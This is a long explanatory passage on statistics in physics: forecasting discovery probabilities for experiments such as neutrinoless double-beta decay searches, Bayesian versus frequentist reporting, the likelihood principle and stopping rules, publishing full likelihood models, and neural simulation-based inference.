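Physicists have to justify an experiment before they build it, so a proposal usually includes a forecast of what the experiment could detect. The power of a test is the probability that it will reject the null hypothesis at a chosen threshold if the signal has a stated size. The median expected significance is the number of sigmas that half of such experiments would exceed if the signal had that size. The expected limit is the median upper limit they would set if there were no signal. Physicists calculate each of these numbers for an assumed signal size, which may be zero, and none depends on how probable that size is.

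Bayesians can also calculate a discovery probability, which averages the power over what physicists believe about the signal.

### Why 6 sigma expected can mean a one-in-three chance

Suppose an experiment will record 1,000,000 background events on average, and a signal of the nominal size would add 6,000. The background count has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}=1{,}000$, so the expected significance is 6 sigma. The actual significance will scatter around 6 with a standard deviation of 1, so it has an 84 percent probability of exceeding 5.

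Now suppose theorists can predict the signal only to within a third, so the expected significance is itself $6\pm2$. The two variances add, as they do in any forecast:

$$P(Z>5)=\Phi\left(\frac{6-5}{\sqrt{1^2+2^2}}\right)=\Phi(0.45)=0.67$$

If the signal has an even chance of existing, the probability of a 5 sigma result halves to about 34 percent, because background alone almost never produces one. The table also gives the results for a weaker experiment.

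| Belief about the signal | 6 sigma expected | 4 sigma expected |
|---|---|---|
| It has exactly the nominal size | 84% | 16% |
| Its size is uncertain by 2 sigma | 67% | 33% |
| The same, with an even chance of existing | 34% | 16% |

Uncertainty about the signal's size lowers the stronger experiment's chance of success but raises the weaker one's, because the weaker one needs a larger signal than expected. Four times as much data would raise the 67 percent to 96 percent but the 34 percent only to 48 percent, and no amount of data could raise the latter above 50 percent.

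The 84 percent figure is still useful for comparing two designs, since the signal would be the same for both. It is misleading only when someone reads it as the chance of a discovery.

### Repeating a 3-sigma result

A similar calculation can predict the result of repeating an experiment that gave a 3-sigma result. With a flat prior for the size of the effect, the predicted significance of an identical repeat is centred on 3 sigma, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$ sigma. The repeat has a 50 percent chance of reaching 3 sigma and about an 8 percent chance of reaching 5 sigma.

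Under a flat prior, the first result is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the null hypothesis has some probability of being true, the first result is more likely to have been a lucky fluctuation, and both chances fall. The table uses Gaussian priors centred on zero for the size of the effect.

| Belief before the first experiment | Repeat reaches 3 sigma | Repeat reaches 5 sigma |
|---|---|---|
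| Effect certain, flat prior | 50% | 8% |
| Even odds, prior width of 100 sigma | 24% | 4% |
| Even odds, prior width of 2.8 sigma | 38% | 4% |
| 1 percent, prior width of 2.8 sigma | 6% | 0.7% |

A width of 2.8 sigma favours the effect more than any other width for a Gaussian prior of this kind, and it gives the Bayes factor of 18 to 1 mentioned earlier. Even with this prior, the repeat is more likely than not to fall short of 3 sigma.

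A frequentist can reach a similar conclusion by counting. In the example of a million searches, of which 1 in 1,000 was for a real effect, 1,849 reached 3 sigma. Identical repeats would confirm about 250 of these, or 14 percent. The spread of $\sqrt2$ is correct across all pairs of experiments, but not for the pairs that physicists select because the first result was striking.

### The chance of seeing neutrinoless double-beta decay

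Some nuclei decay by turning two neutrons into two protons, and emit two electrons and two antineutrinos. If neutrinos are their own antiparticles, in which case physicists call them Majorana particles, the same nuclei should occasionally decay without emitting any antineutrinos. Nobody has observed this. If the exchange of ordinary light neutrinos causes the decay, its half-life $T$ is given by

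$$\frac1T=G\,|M|^2\,m_{\beta\beta}^2$$

Physicists can calculate $G$ precisely, but their values for the nuclear matrix element $M$ differ by up to a factor of three. The effective mass $m_{\beta\beta}$ is a weighted sum of the three neutrino masses. The terms in this sum have unknown phases and can cancel. The effective mass is at least about 18 meV (thousandths of an electron volt) in the inverted ordering, but it can be zero in the normal ordering.

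*Discovery probability of next-generation neutrinoless double-β decay experiments*, by Agostini, Benato and Detwiler (2017), argued that the design of these experiments should be guided by their chance of making a discovery rather than by the limits they could set. They defined an experiment's discovery sensitivity as the half-life at which it has a 50 percent chance of reaching at least 3 sigma. For LEGEND-1000, a planned germanium detector, this was $4.5\times10^{27}$ years after five years of running. By their figures, the expected counts at that half-life would be 3.6 signal events and 0.8 background events. Five events would be almost 3 sigma, and the probability of seeing at least five is 46 percent.

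They then averaged over $m_{\beta\beta}$, using a distribution from a Bayesian fit to the existing data:

$$P_{\text{disc}}=\int P(\ge 3\sigma\mid m_{\beta\beta})\;p(m_{\beta\beta}\mid d)\;dm_{\beta\beta}$$

In the inverted ordering, the next generation of experiments was almost certain to see a signal within five years. In the normal ordering, the best experiments had about a 50 percent chance or more of seeing one. These figures apply only if neutrinos are Majorana particles, so someone who gives that an even chance would halve them.

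The normal-ordering figure also depends heavily on the prior. Agostini and colleagues used a logarithmic prior for the sum of the three masses. With the lightest mass capped at 100 meV, this prior gives about a 1 percent probability that the lightest mass is below 1 meV. Allen Caldwell and colleagues released a similar analysis on the day the first group submitted theirs. One of their priors was logarithmic in the lightest mass, down to $10^{-7}$ eV, which puts about two thirds of the probability below 1 meV. They found a lower chance of discovery. When Agostini and colleagues fixed the lightest mass at zero, the probability of discovery fell to 2 percent or less for every experiment.

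Members of both groups later worked together on *Discovering neutrinoless double-beta decay in the era of precision neutrino cosmology* (Ettengruber, Agostini and colleagues, 2022). The paper first gave the discovery probability for each possible lightest neutrino mass, so that readers could apply their own priors. For the normal ordering and ten years of data from three experiments combined, this probability is zero below 1 meV and approaches 100 percent above about 60 meV. With a flat prior for the lightest mass, the overall probability was as high as 80 percent without cosmological data, and 20 to 60 percent with the limit of 120 meV that cosmologists placed at the time on the sum of the masses.

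### How the double-beta forecasts have fared

Since then, the evidence has moved towards the cases where a discovery is less likely. Oscillation experiments now disfavour the inverted ordering, for which a discovery had seemed almost certain. If taken at face value, the DESI limit of 64 meV on the sum of the masses means that the lightest mass is at most about 4 meV, and the three experiments would then have little chance of a discovery. Ge, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Neutrinoless Double Beta Decay in Light of JUNO First Data*, found that JUNO's first results and the cosmological limits together make an effective mass below 1 meV more probable. Penedo and Petcov (2026), in *The meV frontier of neutrinoless double beta decay in the JUNO era*, therefore worked out under what conditions the effective mass must exceed 1 or 5 meV in the normal ordering.

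New nuclear calculations weaken the forecasts even for the inverted ordering. In *Global Ab initio Neutrino Mass Limits from Neutrinoless Double-Beta Decay*, Shickele, Jokiniemi and colleagues (2026) calculated matrix elements from the forces between nucleons and used these values, which are smaller than most earlier ones. The 2017 forecast gave nEXO, a planned xenon detector, a discovery sensitivity of 9 to 22 meV. With the new matrix elements, the same half-life corresponds to about 22 to 38 meV, so nEXO would no longer reach the inverted ordering's minimum of 18 meV. Shickele and colleagues found that no single planned experiment could exclude the whole inverted range, although all of them together could. Smaller matrix elements also weaken the existing limits, so larger effective masses remain possible, which partly makes up for the lost sensitivity.

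One experiment in the 2017 forecast has finished. Agostini and colleagues gave KamLAND-Zen 800, a xenon detector in Japan, a significant chance of a discovery if the neutrino mass ordering was inverted. Abe, Araki and colleagues (2024), in *Search for Majorana Neutrinos with the Complete KamLAND-Zen Dataset*, reported a best fit of zero signal events. Because the forecast was well short of certain, this single failure is weak evidence about whether it was reasonable.

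For the same result, the expected limit on the half-life, which is the median lower limit from simulations without a signal, was $2.4\times10^{26}$ years after the physicists included data from the detector's earlier phase. The actual limit was $3.8\times10^{26}$ years, and only 20 percent of the simulations gave a stronger one, so the limit is partly luck. Agostini and colleagues had allowed for similar luck in earlier data by using the experiments' expected limits instead of their actual ones. Bayes' theorem does not justify discarding part of the data in this way, and doing so made large masses, and hence a discovery, look somewhat more probable.

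LEGEND-200, the smaller predecessor of LEGEND-1000, is still far from its goal, which *First results from LEGEND-200 on the search for neutrinoless double beta decay* (Saleh, 2025) gives as a discovery sensitivity beyond $10^{27}$ years. *Results of the LEGEND-200 experiment* (2025) reports no signal in the first year and a limit of $0.5\times10^{26}$ years. The background was higher than predicted, though lower than in any previous experiment of this kind. A discovery probability accounts for such surprises only if the forecaster also averages over uncertainty about the detector's performance.

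### Forecasting a Bayes factor

Physicists can also forecast how strongly future data will favour one model over another. Roberto Trotta did this for the Planck satellite in *Forecasting the Bayes factor of a future observation* (2007), before its launch. He compared a model in which density fluctuations in the early universe were equally strong on all scales, so that the spectral index, $n_S$, was exactly 1, with an alternative in which $n_S$ could differ from 1. Existing data gave $n_S$ as about $0.95\pm0.015$. With a Gaussian prior of width 0.2 for the alternative, those data gave odds of 17 to 1 against $n_S=1$.

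Trotta calculated the predictive distribution of Planck's future data, averaging over the two models and their parameters. He then calculated the Bayes factor that each possible result would give. Assuming that Planck would measure $n_S$ to within 0.004, he found a 92.8 percent probability that the data would give odds above about 150 to 1 against $n_S=1$, and a 6.1 percent probability that they would favour $n_S=1$. Widening the prior from 0.2 to 1 lowered the first probability only to about 80 percent.

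Trotta calculated that Planck could support $n_S=1$ by at most 20 to 1. His formula leaves out a factor of $\sqrt{2\pi}$ from the Gaussian prior, so the correct figure is 50 to 1. The mistake hardly affects the other probabilities.

Planck's final measurement, published in 2018, was $0.965\pm0.004$, more than 8 standard deviations below 1. Trotta's forecast was right about both the precision and the outcome. This is only weak evidence for his method, because a forecaster who gave the same outcome a 50 percent chance would have done about half as well.

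Much of the forecast also restated what cosmologists already believed. Odds of 17 to 1 leave a 5.6 percent probability that $n_S=1$, which is close to the 6.1 percent probability that Planck would favour it. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* explains the general rule with a small example. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) considers an analyst who has seen five successes in a row and compares a fixed success rate of one half with an unknown rate. If the two hypotheses started out equally probable and every unknown rate was equally credible, the unknown rate now has a probability of 84.2 percent. Another success, which has a probability of 80 percent, would raise this to 90.1 percent, and a failure would lower it to 60.4 percent. The average is

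$$0.801\times0.901+0.199\times0.604=0.842$$

which is exactly where she started. A physicist who expects the next experiment to make her more confident, on average, should already be more confident. Trotta's calculation therefore could not tell cosmologists which model to prefer, but it did tell them that Planck would probably settle the matter. *The decisive future of inflation* applies the same idea to models of the universe's early expansion. *The decisive future of inflation* (2018) also warns that Gaussian curves, which make such forecasts easy to compute, may describe the future data poorly.

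### Planning with a prior, reporting without one

Physicists planning an experiment need some view of which signals are plausible. Quoting the expected significance for a nominal signal does not avoid this, because someone has to choose the signal's size. But physicists who use a prior to plan an experiment don't have to use it when they report the result. Agostini and colleagues, for example, averaged over a Bayesian posterior to forecast how often experiments would pass a frequentist 3-sigma test, which anyone can later apply to the data without knowing the prior.

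Carzon and colleagues use prior beliefs as the weights in their version of the Feldman–Cousins method. The intervals keep their coverage only if physicists choose the weights without looking at the data, for example by using simulated data. The weights may also come from an earlier experiment, but physicists must then leave that experiment's data out of the final analysis.

Ettengruber and colleagues instead put a prior into the definition of a discovery. They started from even odds and required posterior odds of more than 10 to 1 for the decay. They found that this threshold is numerically similar to a 3-sigma test, and estimated that fewer than 0.2 percent of experiments without a signal would pass it. But a reader who initially gave the decay a 1 percent probability would reach only 9 percent at that threshold, so she would not call it a discovery.

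People who seek funding for an experiment by using priors to argue that it will probably find an effect should, to be consistent Bayesians, lower their probability for the effect if the experiment does not find it. Ettengruber and colleagues say that if cosmologists measure a sum of neutrino masses above the minimum and no decay appears, this would strongly indicate that neutrinos are not Majorana particles. Their numbers support a weaker conclusion. For a measured sum of $100\pm20$ meV, the discovery probability was between 20 and 80 percent, depending on the matrix elements. A physicist who initially gave Majorana neutrinos a 50 percent probability would still give them between 17 and 44 percent after a failed search.

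## What a published result should contain

Physicists who use a prior to plan an experiment can still leave it out of the result, and many particle physicists think they always should. They argue against publishing a posterior because it depends on somebody's beliefs, and a published result has to serve readers with different beliefs. The underlying worry appears in a Physics Today article: "it surely seems suspect to inject subjective judgments into an experimental investigation".

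### The case against publishing posteriors

In *Overcoming priors anxiety*, D'Agostini says that science needs belief. He thinks the only objective thing in science is the reading of a digital scale, and that turning readings into knowledge requires beliefs about instruments, calibrations and other people's work. Readers differ, but he thinks coherent people who share the same evidence will agree about almost everything except the questions at the edge of current research.

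Prior beliefs noticeably affect the posterior only at that edge. Readers with different priors can all use the same posterior for the mass of the Z boson, but they may not be able to share one from a search that finds nothing. D'Agostini imagines a physicist who looks for magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole, using a cheap detector of one square metre, and sees none in a day. With a flat prior, he is 95 percent sure that fewer than 3 monopoles a day cross each square metre, or 1,095 a year, and must assign a 5 percent probability to a higher flux. He would not believe a higher flux was that likely, because detectors of about 1,000 square metres have run for years without a convincing signal.

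### Imagined repetitions

Prosper disputes the frequentist claim that a confidence interval depends on nobody's beliefs. A common defence of coverage compares publishing a 95 percent interval to drawing from an urn where 95 percent of the balls are true statements. Each experiment has a different urn, but about 95 percent of all published intervals should still contain the true value. Prosper objects that nobody can inspect urns that physicists only imagine, and that a few people could change the confidence level of every published result by imagining different ones. He quotes Fisher, himself an opponent of Bayesian inference, who called such populations "products of the statistician's imagination". Prosper concludes that physicists have to choose between two subjective theories.

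Bayesian and frequentist methods both require judgement, but Bayesian methods require more. Both need a statistical model, and physicists can test much of it, for example by firing electrons of known energy into the detector. Bayesian methods also need a prior, and no calibration can settle how plausible a new particle is. Two readers may agree about the detector to within a few percent and still differ by a factor of a thousand on the odds that the particle exists.

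### Publishing the likelihood

Physicists can also publish the likelihood, which needs no prior and which readers can combine with their own. D'Agostini recommends this for searches at the limit of a detector's sensitivity. He admits that likelihoods are degrees of belief too, but considers them much less critical than priors. To make them easier to read, he divides the likelihood of each signal rate $r$ by the likelihood of no signal:

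$$\mathcal{R}(r)=\frac{P(x\mid r)}{P(x\mid 0)}$$

Here $x$ is the observed count. The data leave the odds between a given rate and no signal unchanged where $\mathcal{R}$ is 1, and practically rule the rate out where $\mathcal{R}$ is close to 0. For the monopole detector, $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.05 at 1,095 monopoles a year but 0.997 at one a year, so a reader can see that the experiment could not distinguish one a year from none. *Ratio of counts vs ratio of rates in Poisson processes* (2020) warns that a probabilistic upper limit makes no sense, and can badly mislead, if a reader's beliefs are concentrated where $\mathcal{R}$ is flat.

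D'Agostini's harder example is an experiment that expects one background event a day and records five. The p-value is 0.4 percent. A flat prior gives a posterior that peaks at 4 signal events a day and looks like a convincing discovery, whereas a prior proportional to $1/r$ puts all the probability at zero. The physicists believe neither. The function to publish is

$$\mathcal{R}(r)=e^{-r}(1+r)^5$$

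which reaches 57 at $r=4$. Suppose a reader gives the signal a 1 percent probability and spreads it evenly over rates from 0 to 10 a day. The average of $\mathcal{R}$ over that range is 31, so she should raise her probability to 24 percent. If a second day brings no events, she multiplies by $e^{-r}$ before averaging, and her probability falls back to 1.4 percent.

*Confidence limits* adds that physicists who publish $\mathcal{R}$ need not decide beforehand whether they are claiming a discovery or setting a limit. *Inferring the intensity of Poisson processes*, which D'Agostini wrote with Pia Astone, calls likelihoods, rescaled or not, "the most objective way of reporting the result". A committed subjectivist thus accepts most of the objectivity argument about how to report results and rejects only the idea that it favours confidence intervals.

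Cousins gives similar advice from the other side of the debate. He wants physicists to report the observation and the statistical model, so that readers can calculate intervals by any method they like. Together these provide more information than the likelihood alone, because the model also gives the probabilities of observations that did not occur.

### The likelihood principle and stopping rules

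Statisticians have long disagreed about whether readers need those other probabilities. According to the likelihood principle, if two experiments give proportional likelihoods for the same parameter, they should lead to the same conclusions about it. Bayesians normally obey this principle, because a constant factor in the likelihood cancels from the posterior. Frequentists violate it whenever they calculate a p-value or a confidence interval, as KARMEN's limits showed. Jeffreys mocked p-value tests, in which a hypothesis can be rejected because "it has not predicted observable results that have not occurred".

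Cousins illustrates the principle with two physicists who each measure the efficiency $\varepsilon$ of a trigger, the system that decides which collisions to record. One of them examines exactly 100 events and finds that 10 pass. His colleague, working on a different experiment, examines events until 10 have passed, and this happens to take 100. Their likelihoods are

$$\mathcal{L}_1(\varepsilon)=\frac{100!}{10!\,90!}\,\varepsilon^{10}(1-\varepsilon)^{90},\qquad \mathcal{L}_2(\varepsilon)=\frac{99!}{9!\,90!}\,\varepsilon^{10}(1-\varepsilon)^{90}$$

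The second likelihood has a smaller constant because the last event must be a pass, so only the other nine passes can fall anywhere among the first 99 events. The two likelihoods differ by a factor of 10 at every value of $\varepsilon$, so according to the likelihood principle the physicists have learned the same thing about their triggers.

Their frequentist results nevertheless differ. The colleague stopped at her tenth pass, so 10 in 100 tends to overestimate the efficiency, and the unbiased estimate is 9 in 99. To find the upper end of his confidence interval, the first physicist calculates the probability of at most 10 passes in 100 events. The colleague calculates the probability of needing at least 100 events to get 10 passes, which equals the probability of at most 9 passes in the first 99. At an efficiency of 17 percent, his probability is 3.6 percent and hers is 1.9 percent. A central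 95 percent interval excludes values for which either tail probability is below 2.5 percent, so his interval includes 17 percent and hers does not.

| Result | Stop after 100 events | Stop at the 10th pass |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased estimate | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 4.9% to 17.6% | 4.9% to 16.6% |
| 95% credible interval, flat prior | 5.6% to 17.5% | 5.6% to 17.5% |
| Posterior mean, Jeffreys prior | 10.4% | 10.0% |

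The last row shows a problem for objective Bayesians. Jeffreys's rule averages over data that might have occurred, so the prior it gives also depends on the stopping rule. The prior is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-1/2}(1-\varepsilon)^{-1/2}$ for the first physicist and $\varepsilon^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)^{-1/2}$ for the second. Using the rule therefore violates the likelihood principle, though only slightly here.

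Many people find it outrageous that the reason for stopping an experiment should not matter. The statistician Leonard Savage, later a leading subjectivist, first heard the idea in 1952 and thought it scandalous that anyone would advance something "so patently wrong". He changed his mind, and wrote that he could scarcely believe some people resisted an idea "so patently right".

The frequentist defence is strongest when a physicist uses her results to decide when to stop collecting data. Suppose the true effect is zero, and she checks her data after each of ten equal batches, stopping if the usual 95 percent interval excludes zero. She has a 19 percent chance of finding a false effect, rather than 5 percent. With no limit on the number of batches, she is certain to find one eventually. Her likelihood when she stops is the same as if she had planned that sample size from the start, so a reader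 who sees only the likelihood cannot tell that she chose when to stop based on her results. A Bayesian with a flat prior would also report a 95 percent credible interval that excludes zero.

If a Bayesian gives an effect of exactly zero a nonzero prior probability and spreads the rest over a proper prior, the chance that his Bayes factor ever reaches 20 to 1 against a true null is at most 5 percent, however often he checks the data. He can therefore ignore the stopping rule without often being misled. Flat-prior intervals carry no such guarantee, and physicists routinely use flat priors. They should therefore publish the stopping rule along with the likelihood. This takes one sentence, and readers who consider the stopping rule irrelevant can ignore it.

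### Two instruments of unequal precision

Frequentists who use the probabilities of unobserved data have to decide which unobserved data to include. David Cox showed in 1957 that including all of it can give absurd results. Suppose a physicist tosses a coin to choose between two balances, one with a Gaussian error of 10 grams and the other 0.1 gram, and then weighs an object once. The sensible 68 percent interval is the reading plus or minus the error of the balance she used.

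She can get shorter intervals on average by counting the coin toss as part of the experiment. If she quotes plus or minus 4.8 grams for the poor balance and 0.5 gram for the good one, the first interval contains the true weight 37 percent of the time and the second practically always. Coverage over all repetitions is still 68 percent, and the average interval is about half as wide. But once she knows that she used the poor balance, calling the result a 68 percent interval is misleading. Cox wrote that "the unconditional test is surely no good" if the aim is to learn from the data in hand.

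Conditioning means considering only repetitions that share some feature of the actual data. The feature must give information about the precision of the measurement but none about the parameter itself, as the choice of balance does. Luc Demortier gives the example of a particle that decays either into hadrons, whose energies the detector measures poorly, or into leptons, whose energies it measures well. The quantum randomness of the decay takes the place of the coin toss. In an experiment that runs for a fixed time to measure a branching ratio, the number of decays recorded would vary between repetitions. Cousins points out that these arguments support fixing this number at its observed value in simulations, although many physicists assume that it should vary there too.

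Cox's example makes Prosper's complaint concrete, because the coverage is 37, 68 or nearly 100 percent depending on which repetitions one imagines. Almost everyone agrees on which repetitions to use here, but in other problems there may be several features of the data to condition on, or none, and frequentists have no general rule for choosing. Bayesians condition on everything observed, which leaves a single data set and its likelihood, but no repetitions for calculating coverage. In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that anyone who accepts conditioning in cases like Cox's, and also accepts that a summary containing all the information about a parameter is as good as the full data, must accept the likelihood principle. Statisticians still dispute his proof. Cousins advises being very cautious when a confidence interval badly violates the likelihood principle, and equally cautious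 when a Bayesian interval has badly wrong coverage.

### What each field reports

Particle physicists mostly report confidence intervals and p-values, and astronomers mostly report posteriors. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026) relates this partly to prior knowledge. Particle physicists want discovery claims to hold regardless of anyone's prior, whereas astronomers often know a good deal about an event before they observe it.

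For example, if mergers of two black holes or neutron stars are spread evenly through space, the number at a distance $d$ is proportional to the area of a sphere of that radius, which gives a prior proportional to $d^2$. Astronomers can also use the known positions of galaxies. In 2017 they combined these with a map of where a gravitational-wave signal might have come from to find the glowing debris of two merged neutron stars.

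Few people would object to such priors, because they describe real populations. Gravitational-wave astronomers also publish posteriors as lists of sample parameter values. A reader who prefers another prior can reweight each sample by the ratio of the new prior to the old one. Replacing $d^2$ with a flat prior, for example, means counting a sample at 100 million light-years four times as heavily as one at 200 million. Readers with different beliefs can therefore use the same published posterior if the prior is stated. The method fails only where the old prior left too few samples to reweight.

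Cousins says that in particle physics it is "fairly mandatory" for an interval's stated level to match its coverage, even when the method is Bayesian. To check this, physicists fix the true values of all the parameters, simulate many experiments, analyse each one as they would the real data, and count how often the interval contains the true value. They should repeat this for every plausible combination of true values, but that is impossible with many nuisance parameters, so they test the best fit and some values one or two standard deviations away.

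Cousins is dismayed when physicists claim that Bayesians do not care about such checks. Pure subjectivists may not, but most of the pragmatic Bayesians he has met at statistics workshops do. James Berger, who advocates objective priors, calls analyses "pseudo-Bayes" if they use constant priors or priors adjusted until the answer looks nice. He says these analyses lack the guarantees of a careful Bayesian analysis, so physicists have to validate them in some other way.

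Cousins has long urged physicists to report each result using several statistical methods and to study how each method would perform in repeated experiments. Readers can be reassured if the methods agree, and are reminded that the methods answer different questions if they don't. Software for such comparisons existed by the time of the Higgs discovery, but in 2018 he thought too few physicists demanded them.

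### Releasing the full model

Readers who want to apply their own methods need more than a central value and an error. Many experiments supply a covariance matrix, which lists the errors on several quantities and their correlations. Dorigo (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Ordering*, shows how much information this can lose. Suppose two measurements of the same quantity give $1.5\pm0.15$ and $1.0\pm0.10$ and share a 20 percent uncertainty in their overall scale. Their weighted average is 1.15. But if a reader builds the covariance matrix from the measured values, as people often do, the best fit is 0.88, lower than both measurements. The lower measurement gets too much weight because its scale error, calculated as a percentage of the measured value, is smaller.

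In the correct model, the difference between the two readings gives no information about the true value, just as the choice of balance gives none about the weight. Using the approximate covariance matrix makes the answer depend on that difference. Checking coverage does not always reveal this error. In one of Dorigo's examples, the exact and approximate methods both have exactly 68.27 percent coverage, but in about 7.6 percent of experiments only one of the two intervals includes the true value.

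A published likelihood curve for the parameter of interest is better but incomplete. Cousins warns against combining the profile likelihoods of two experiments, because the experiments may share nuisance parameters. Suppose two experiments each measure a mass with a statistical error of 0.3 GeV and rely on the same energy calibration, which is uncertain by 0.4 GeV. Each reports a total error of 0.5 GeV, and a reader who multiplied their profile likelihoods would get a combined error of 0.35 GeV. The correct error is 0.45 GeV, because averaging does not reduce the shared calibration error. To calculate it, the reader needs the full likelihoods, with the nuisance parameters still in them.

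Physicists at CERN's confidence-limits workshop in 2000 agreed that experiments should publish their likelihoods, but this took about two decades to become routine. In *HS3*, Burgard, Schulz and colleagues (2026) attribute the delay partly to physicists' fear that outsiders would misuse the Large Hadron Collider's models, which had up to thousands of nuisance parameters. The files also depended on particular versions of one program, ROOT. Meanwhile, theorists who wanted to test their own ideas reconstructed approximate likelihoods from published tables. *Reinterpretation of LHC Results for New Physics* (2020) urged the experiments to release the full likelihoods wherever possible.

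The change came with pyhf, a program that stores a model as readable text. ATLAS physicists began to publish likelihoods in its format, theorists were eager to use them, and the feared false discoveries did not appear. *Publishing statistical models* (Cranmer, Kraml and colleagues, 2021) then made the general case for releasing complete models. Prosper, a Bayesian critic of coverage, was one of its three editors, so he and Cousins were asking for the same thing.

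Burgard and colleagues propose HS3, a common format that does not depend on any one program. Several ATLAS analyses already use it, and two independent programs produced nearly identical likelihood curves from the same HS3 file. Most CMS analyses still contain components that the format cannot express. An HS3 file stores the observed data separately from the probability distributions, so a frequentist can simulate repeated experiments from it and a Bayesian can evaluate the likelihood. Priors are optional and kept separate from the likelihood. Publishing an HS3 file therefore meets the objectivity argument more fully than publishing a confidence interval.

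The main limitation is that physicists build the model around the signal they had in mind. Belle II, an experiment in Japan, measured how often a charged B meson decays into a kaon and two neutrinos, and found a rate 2.7 sigma above the Standard Model's. A different theory would change the kaons' energies, and therefore how many the detector catches, so a reader cannot just rescale the result. Gärtner (2025), in *Accelerating Discovery*, solves this by reweighting the simulated decays according to the new theory and rebuilding the likelihood. He found that an unknown particle with a mass of 2.1 GeV, produced together with the kaon, fits the data better than the Standard Model, with a significance of 3.0 sigma. He reported Bayesian credible intervals for the mass and rate, and ran frequentist tests on the same likelihood. Belle II has released this likelihood, and physicists at LHCb, an experiment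 at CERN, have adopted the method.

### Likelihoods learned from simulations

For some data, nobody can write the likelihood down. A program that simulates a collision makes a long series of random choices, from the first quarks and gluons to the signals in the detector. To find the probability of one particular set of signals, a physicist would have to add up every hidden history $z$ that could have produced it:

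$$p(x\mid\mu)=\int p(x\mid z)\,p(z\mid\mu)\,dz$$

The program can easily generate examples of $x$ for any $\mu$, but the integral is usually far too large to calculate. Physicists have traditionally reduced each collision to one or two numbers and filled histograms with them, which discards information. In simulation-based inference, they instead train a neural network on the simulated examples.

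In the Bayesian version, a neural network can learn the posterior directly. Given data $x$, the network produces a distribution $q(\mu\mid x)$. To train it, the physicist draws many values of $\mu$ from her prior, simulates data for each one, and adjusts the network to maximize the average of $\ln q(\mu\mid x)$ over the simulated pairs. With enough examples and a flexible enough network, $q$ approaches the true posterior. She includes nuisance parameters by varying them in the simulation. The prior is built into the trained network, so a reader who prefers a different one has to reweight the result.

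For a frequentist analysis, a network can learn a likelihood ratio. The physicist simulates equal numbers of events under two hypotheses and trains the network to tell them apart. Its ideal output is

$$s(x)=\frac{p(x\mid\mu_1)}{p(x\mid\mu_1)+p(x\mid\mu_0)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{p(x\mid\mu_1)}{p(x\mid\mu_0)}=\frac{s(x)}{1-s(x)}$$

An output of 0.8 means the event is four times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. The method uses no prior for $\mu$. It suits colliders because the ratios for independent events can be multiplied together, but small errors multiply as well. If the network overestimates every ratio by 0.1 percent, the combined ratio for 10,000 events is wrong by a factor of about 22,000.

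*An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (2024) develops the ratio method for a full-scale analysis with many systematic uncertainties. ATLAS physicists used it to look for Higgs bosons with masses far above the usual 125 GeV, which quantum mechanics allows for a very short time. These bosons interfere with other processes, so a stronger signal adds events in some parts of the data and removes them from others, and no single histogram is best for every signal strength. Using the same collisions as an earlier analysis, the physicists raised the expected significance from 0.5 to 1.3 sigma. The observed significance was 2.5 sigma, partly through luck.

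Because a network can give a wrong answer with a small uncertainty, Bayesians and frequentists both test its output on simulated data with known true values. A Bayesian draws the true values from the prior and checks that the network's 68 percent credible regions contain them 68 percent of the time. This check averages over the prior, and a network that returned the prior whatever the data would pass it. Physicists therefore also compare the network with slower, established methods where these exist, and check whether its posterior predicts data like those observed. A frequentist fixes the true value, checks how often the network's confidence intervals contain it, and repeats this for other values. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* stresses that the meaning of either test depends on what the physicist treats as random.

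Frequentists can also protect against errors in the network by using Neyman's construction. They can use the network's output to rank possible data, and run simulated experiments to find which outputs to accept for each parameter value. The intervals then have the right coverage even if the learned ratios are inaccurate, and a poor network only makes them wider than necessary. This requires a very large number of simulations. Bayesians have no equivalent guarantee, but they can correct the network's samples by reweighting them whenever they can calculate the likelihood.

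These guarantees depend on the simulator being accurate. If it describes the detector wrongly, the training and test data share the mistake, and the network can pass every simulated test and still be wrong about real collisions. Dax and colleagues note that nuisance parameters can absorb some of these errors, but each added parameter increases the computation needed to train the network, and some errors do not correspond to any parameter. Physicists can look for the remaining errors only by comparing the simulation with real data, such as events from a control region.
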